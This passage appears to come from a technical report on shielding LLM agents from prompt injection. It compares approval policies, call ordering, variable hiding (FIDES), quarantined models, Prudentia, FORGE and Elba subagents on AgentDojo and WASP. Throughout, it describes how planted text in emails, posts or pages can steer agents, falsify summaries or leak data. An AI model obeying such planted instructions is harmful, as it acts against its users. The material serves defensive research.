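The four-label policy has the lowest false-positive rate, but it lets through more than twice as many attacks as the 14-label policy. The first three extra labels seem worth adding, because they cut successful attacks by 9.4 points and raise false positives by only half a point. The last four cut successful attacks by just 1.5 points and raise false positives by 1.3 points.

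In the worked example, trusting internal sources reduced false blocks from 120 to 50. Before keeping that change, the developer should plant an instruction in every kind of content that the new labels mark as trusted, including any field a customer can fill in. A current model may ignore the instruction, in which case the test would show little about whether the rule works. The developer therefore needs to make the model obey, as Zhou and colleagues did by replacing its prompt with the attacker's text. If a covered call then runs without approval, and an outsider could have written the instruction, the developer has to remove that source from the trusted list and count the false blocks again.

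Exempt tools need a similar test. For `save_draft`, the developer can have the model write a draft addressed to an outsider and then try to send it with each of the other tools. If one of them sends the draft without a check, exempting `save_draft` has removed 30 false blocks but also opened a path for an attack.

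## Redesigning the agent so that fewer calls are blocked

Trusting more sources and exempting more tools reduce false blocks by checking less. A developer can also keep the rule as it is and change the agent so that untrusted text reaches the main model later or not at all.

### Making the sensitive calls first

In the trade-fair run, the agent could have deleted the old budget and shared the rota without approval if it had done both before fetching the fair's website. Deleting the booking form would still have needed approval. Reordering the calls this way would have removed two of the three false blocks without changing any label or condition.

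An agent is unlikely to choose this order unless it knows about the rule. The developer can use the system prompt to list the tools that need a trusted context and to tell the model to make any call it can already specify before it reads outside text. Skipping unnecessary reads also helps. In one AgentDojo task that Costa and colleagues examined, the agent lowered the trust of its context by fetching a list of Slack channels, although the user had already named the channel.

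Sometimes the agent can't move a sensitive call ahead of reading untrusted text, because the user may have asked for a particular order or the call may need information from the text. Acting early also means acting on less information. If the agent deletes the old budget before opening the user's mail, it won't see a colleague's request to keep the file in time. Avoiding one approval isn't worth losing a file, so early deletion suits files with a backup.

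No published test measures the effect of ordering separately, so it is unclear how many false blocks it would remove. But it takes little work to try, and a developer can compare the two orders in shadow mode.

### Keeping untrusted text in variables

If the agent has to fetch untrusted text before a sensitive call, the program can keep the text away from the main model. FIDES, the system that Costa's team designed, does this with variables, which are names that stand for stored text:

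1. A tool returns a result, and the program compares the label on each part with the context label.
2. If showing a part to the model would make the context label more restrictive, the program stores that part and shows the model only a name, such as `#emails`.
3. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call.
4. Before that call runs, the program replaces the name with the stored text and checks the labels.

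The context stays trusted because the model sees only the name of the variable that holds the untrusted text. The agent can still see parts that are already trusted, such as a verified sender or the time an email arrived. If a task requires the hidden text, the model can open the variable, but doing so makes the context untrusted.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary to Priya, who didn't receive them. `send_email` runs if the context is trusted or if Priya is already allowed to read the content.

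| Step | Plain agent | Variables only | Variables and a quarantined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the emails | the model reads them, and the context becomes untrusted | the program stores them as `#emails`, and the context stays trusted | the same as with variables only |
| Write the summary | the main model writes it | the main model has to open `#emails`, and the context becomes untrusted | a second model writes it, and the program stores it as `#summary` |
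| Send it to Priya | stops | stops | runs |

Variables alone would be enough if the user wanted to forward the emails unchanged, because the model could pass `#emails` straight to `send_email`. But to summarize them, some model has to read the text. The quarantined model, which has no tools, does this, and the program stores its answer in another variable. Willison proposed dividing the work this way in 2023.

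An attacker who wrote one of the emails can still control the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of planted text that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Planted text could also make the model return a false summary, which the agent would send to Priya without reading. But the planted text can't change the recipient or make the agent open other files, because the main model chose those steps without seeing it.

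### Limited answers

Sometimes the main model needs to learn something from the hidden text before it can continue. The program can let it see a limited answer, such as yes or no or one item from a fixed list. In another example from Costa's team, the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails into a variable.
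2. The quarantined model answers whether there is a meeting request, and the program accepts only yes or no.
3. The main model opens that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
5. The main model creates the event from that variable.

A yes/no answer drawn from untrusted text is still untrusted, so the trusted-action policy would block the event. FIDES records each answer's type in the answer's label, so a developer can make an exception for yes/no answers. Costa and colleagues consider this reasonable because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

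The attacker can still choose the answer. An answer chosen from N options carries at most log₂ N bits, which is one bit for a yes/no answer and three for a choice from eight options. The total grows with each additional answer. Ten yes/no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, which may be enough to steer a long task.

Even one bit matters if it triggers a harmful action, such as deleting the booking form in the trade-fair run. An exception for limited answers seems reasonable for a private calendar entry, but not for a payment or a permanent deletion.

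In the meeting example, the decision depends on one bit, but the event's details come from the email without the main model reading them, so the attacker might choose the participants as well as the time. A developer can check the participants separately, for instance by allowing only addresses in the company directory.

Costa's team left limited answers out of its AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed them, so the results don't show how many false blocks limited answers would prevent.

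### When the next step depends on the text

Hiding works best when the agent can choose its calls without knowing what the text says. Costa and colleagues define this precisely. For every possible state of the data d, let A(d) be the set of call sequences, including the final reply, that complete the task. The steps are fixed if at least one sequence belongs to every A(d):

⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d

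The task "Summarise three emails and send the summary to Priya" meets this condition, because the same sequence of fetching, summarising and sending works whatever the emails contain. "Do what the first email asks" doesn't, because one email might ask for a meeting and another for a file, and no single sequence would handle both correctly.

Costa's team sorted the AgentDojo tasks using this definition:

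| Tasks | Fixed steps, variables are enough | Fixed steps, quarantined model needed | Next step depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

In about a fifth of the 97 tasks, the next step depends on the data. *AgentDyn* counted only six tasks that require a change of plan, apparently using a narrower definition.

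When a task's steps are fixed, a sufficiently capable model can finish without opening any untrusted variable, so the context stays trusted. In other tasks, the model usually has to open an untrusted variable first, and the rule then blocks its sensitive calls as it would in a plain agent. For example, many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of the resulting payments and account changes, as its designers intended.

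Hiding data can also lead an agent to guess. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but the program had hidden the description of the untrusted transaction. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. AgentDojo counted the task as complete, and the agent broke no policy, but on real data the same guess could easily be wrong.

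### What FIDES gained and lost

Costa's team compared FIDES with a plain agent in 2025. With GPT-4o and no attacks, they completed these shares of the tasks:

| Tasks | Plain agent, checks off | Plain agent, checks on | FIDES, checks off | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
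| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the plain agent, averaged over the four groups. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the advantage was 16 points.

FIDES did worse on travel because the policy already allowed many travel tools in an untrusted context. Hiding text there unblocked few calls and gave GPT-4o more chances to confuse variable names or forget to use the quarantined model. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

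The columns with the checks off show the effect of the extra machinery alone. FIDES's task completion rate was 23.7 points lower than the plain agent's with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1. The drop therefore depends heavily on how well the model handles variables, and both models are now old.

Hiding also reduced successful attacks when the checks were off, from 152 against the plain agent to 21 against FIDES. Those 21 were possible because the model could still open a variable and act on its contents. In a stricter version, the model could never open a variable. Costa's team inspected the 12 attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful against that version and found that none had really succeeded. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the three designs.

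### Telling the agent about the rule

The main model in FIDES isn't given the policy that the system enforces, so it may open a variable without taking into account that its next call will then need approval. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid this. Each tool's description states the condition for calling it, and the agent keeps track of its own context label. Before opening a variable, the agent is supposed to call a planning tool, give its reason for needing the text and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the text.

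The table uses the same AgentDojo tasks and HITL load as the earlier comparison of approval policies, again with no attacks:

| Model | Completed: FIDES | Completed: Prudentia | HITL load: FIDES | HITL load: Prudentia | Completed with no approval: FIDES | Completed with no approval: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 61.4% | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 64.3% | 69.8% | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
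| o4-mini | 75.7% | 73.2% | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 80.0% | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia nearly halved interventions. Its task completion rate was also 2.5 points lower, but results varied by 3 to 5 points between repeats, so the drop may be due to chance.

The improvement is much larger with GPT-5. FIDES needed about one intervention for every two completed tasks, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. Hiding without planning did not reduce the total load, which was 40.4 for a plain agent with the same label check. But FIDES finished more tasks than that agent, both overall and without any approval.

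By contrast, Prudentia tripled GPT-4o's HITL load and lowered the share of tasks it finished alone. A developer should therefore test planning with the intended model before relying on it, especially if the model is small or doesn't reason before it answers.

The extra planning also takes time and money. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with o4-mini, the plain agent averaged 2.6 turns, FIDES 3.4 and Prudentia 7.9. With GPT-4o, the average task cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents with the plain agent and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia. Kolluri's team hadn't tried to reduce these costs. A few cents is probably less than the cost of interrupting someone, but it adds up for an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day.

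Giving the model the policy helps it avoid blocked calls, but hidden text in untrusted input can still make a summary false.

### A browser agent that needed approval for nearly everything

The clearest case for hiding comes from WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote one. Attackers plant instructions in posts and issues, or in a link that the agent is told to click. The benchmark has 84 test cases, which combine 21 attacks with two user tasks and two ways of presenting the attack.

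Kolluri's team gave the agent 12 browser actions and required a trusted context for seven of them: clicking, typing, pressing a key, going to an address, switching tabs, and moving back or forward. Hovering, scrolling, opening or closing a tab, and stopping needed no check.

Almost every useful action a browser agent takes is on the restricted list. After each action, the agent receives a text description of the page, including anything strangers have posted there. In a plain agent, one such page makes the context untrusted, so the label check saved almost no approvals on WASP.

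Prudentia marks posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and replaces them with variables. Buttons, text boxes and other parts of the site stay visible and trusted. The agent can then find the comment box or the upvote button without reading the post. Across GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, the results were:

| | Plain agent, always ask | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|
| Average approvals per task | 1.00 to 3.65 | 0 |
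| Attacks that diverted the agent, GitLab | 14.6% to 29.2% | 0% |
| Attacks that diverted the agent, Reddit | 36.1% to 61.1% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, GitLab | 62.5% to 72.9% | 72.9% to 85.4% |
| Tasks completed, Reddit | 25.0% to 47.2% | 50.0% to 63.9% |

Prudentia completed more tasks than the plain agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site and tied in the other. This was partly because the planted instructions often confused the plain agent, while Prudentia's main model never received them. The two agents took a similar number of turns.

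The rule covered the same seven actions throughout. The approvals disappeared because the agent no longer had to read untrusted text before taking those actions. But both user tasks had fixed steps, so this was the best possible case for hiding that text. If the user had asked for a reply to the most helpful comment, the agent would have needed information from the comments to know where to click.

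The result also relies on separating a site's own buttons from what its users post. This is fairly easy on WASP's two simulated sites but harder on a wider range of websites, where Seip and colleagues' screen agent sometimes hid buttons it needed.

The agent can still cause harm even when the separation works. For example, it can upvote a post without knowing what the post says. If the author has replaced a harmless post with a scam since the user last looked, the agent will upvote the scam in the user's name.

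### Checking one argument at a time

Variables also let the program label each argument separately, which it can't do in a plain agent. When the assistant sends `#summary` to Priya, only the body is untrusted, so a developer can require that the decision to send and the recipient both be trusted without blocking the message.

This is a larger change than AGATE's repair, which limited the search for copied text to the fields that transmit data. An attacker can still put a false statement or a harmful link in the body. The developer can refuse bodies that contain untrusted links, but the program can't use labels to determine whether a sentence is true.

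*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a way to check arguments without hiding the text. Its program, FORGE, lets the main model read everything, then traces the destination of a call that sends something out. If untrusted text may have influenced the call, the program takes these steps:

1. It finds every destination in the arguments, such as an email address.
2. It looks for each one in the user's request, in records that the operator maintains, or in another source that the policy trusts.
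3. It refuses the call if any destination is missing from those sources, or if the destination field is empty.

Other rules check whether the user asked for that kind of action. For some arguments, the policy accepts only values from the user or the operator's records.

The team tested these rules on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It also ran the policy from FIDES on the same plain agent, without variables or a quarantined model. The results below come from runs that repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results. The last column excludes attacks in which FORGE refused every call the attacker wanted.

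| Defence | Honest tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With the policy from FIDES | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| With rules on destinations and actions | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports a task completion rate 29 points higher at about the same level of security. The few attacks that still succeeded changed the agent's final reply, which FORGE didn't check.

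The 33.2% comes from running FIDES with an agent that couldn't hide anything, which is not how its designers intended it to work. Kolluri and colleagues found that the full FIDES agent, using GPT-4o, completed 50.3% of AgentDojo tasks without approval. An agent under FORGE's rules completed 57.3% in runs without the repeated request. The set-ups differ, so this 7-point gap is only a rough guide, but it is much smaller than 29 points.

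Checking that a tool call's destination came from a trusted source gives a weaker guarantee than checking that the decision to make the call did. Suppose the user writes, "Read the supplier's report and email Priya if the delivery is late." A false claim of a delay in the report can cause the agent to email Priya. The destination rule allows that email because the user named her, but the trusted-action policy would block it.

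The program also has to check that the recipient is the person the user chose, not just someone named in the request. If the user asks for Priya's notes to go to Marco, both names appear in the request. A rule that only searched the request for the recipient's name would also allow a call prompted by planted text to send Marco's files to Priya.

The destination rule would block some legitimate tasks because they have no trusted destination. For example, the user in Seip's test wanted to make the supermarket payment, but the account number appeared only in untrusted text. A person would still have to confirm that number from another source.

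### Subagents that lose tools as they read

A quarantined model can't follow references from one source to another. If a supplier's web page refers to another document for prices, the model can report this, but it has no tool for opening the document. A subagent, which is a second agent that works on part of the task, can open it if the program restricts the subagent's tools according to what the subagent reads.

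Elba, the system built by Zhou and colleagues, supports this arrangement. For the supplier's prices, it would work as follows:

1. The main agent starts a subagent with its own context label.
2. The subagent reads the supplier's page, and its label becomes untrusted.
3. It can still make calls that the policy allows in that context, such as opening the price list, but it can no longer make calls that need a trusted one.
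4. The program returns its result to the main agent as a sealed value with an untrusted label.
5. The main agent can pass the sealed value to a tool without reading it, so its own context stays trusted.

The subagent can't gain more access by starting another agent, because every new agent inherits at least the same restrictions. The main agent can also impose tighter limits at the start. Elba's agents write small programs, and Elba checks each program's type before running it. If the main agent asks only for a whole number, any program that tries to send a message or change a file fails the check.

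Sealing the subagent's result is as important as restricting the subagent. If the program returned the result as ordinary trusted text, an attacker could plant an instruction in it and have the main agent carry it out with all of its tools.

Zhou's team compared Elba with CaMeL, which writes its whole program before it reads any data and uses a quarantined model for untrusted text. Both systems ran the same Slack tasks and attacks, with the same four models, as in the team's tests of whether newer models still need a rule. These results use AgentDojo's plainest format for planted text:

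| | Elba | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tasks completed, policies off | 64 of 84 | 61 of 84 |
| Honest tasks completed, policies on | 37 of 84 | 20 of 84 |
| Tasks completed under attack, policies on | 195 of 420 | 102 of 420 |

With policies on, Elba completed nearly twice as many tasks, probably in part because it could choose further calls after reading data. But each system used its own policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subagents. Elba also took about three times as long, mainly because it called the model again as new data arrived.

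Elba's policies still block some legitimate tasks. A subagent that has read untrusted text can't take a sensitive action that depends on that text, and the main agent can't decide on the action either without opening the sealed result. Subagents keep tasks from being blocked when they need several harmless steps after reading untrusted text, but a person still has to approve a deletion or payment that depends on that text.

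Private data needs a separate check, because a subagent that has read the user's mail could still leak it by putting it in a web address. The policies in Zhou's experiment would refuse a request that leaks data this way, or any web request made after the agent has read sensitive data. A developer can also avoid the problem by giving the subagent only the part of the task that concerns the website.

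The subagent can still return false information. Suppose an attacker plants a page with a false notice that the trade fair has moved to another week, and the user asks the assistant to send the dates to Priya. The main agent passes the sealed answer to `send_email` without reading it. The email goes to the right person and leaks no private data, but Priya books the team's travel for the wrong week.
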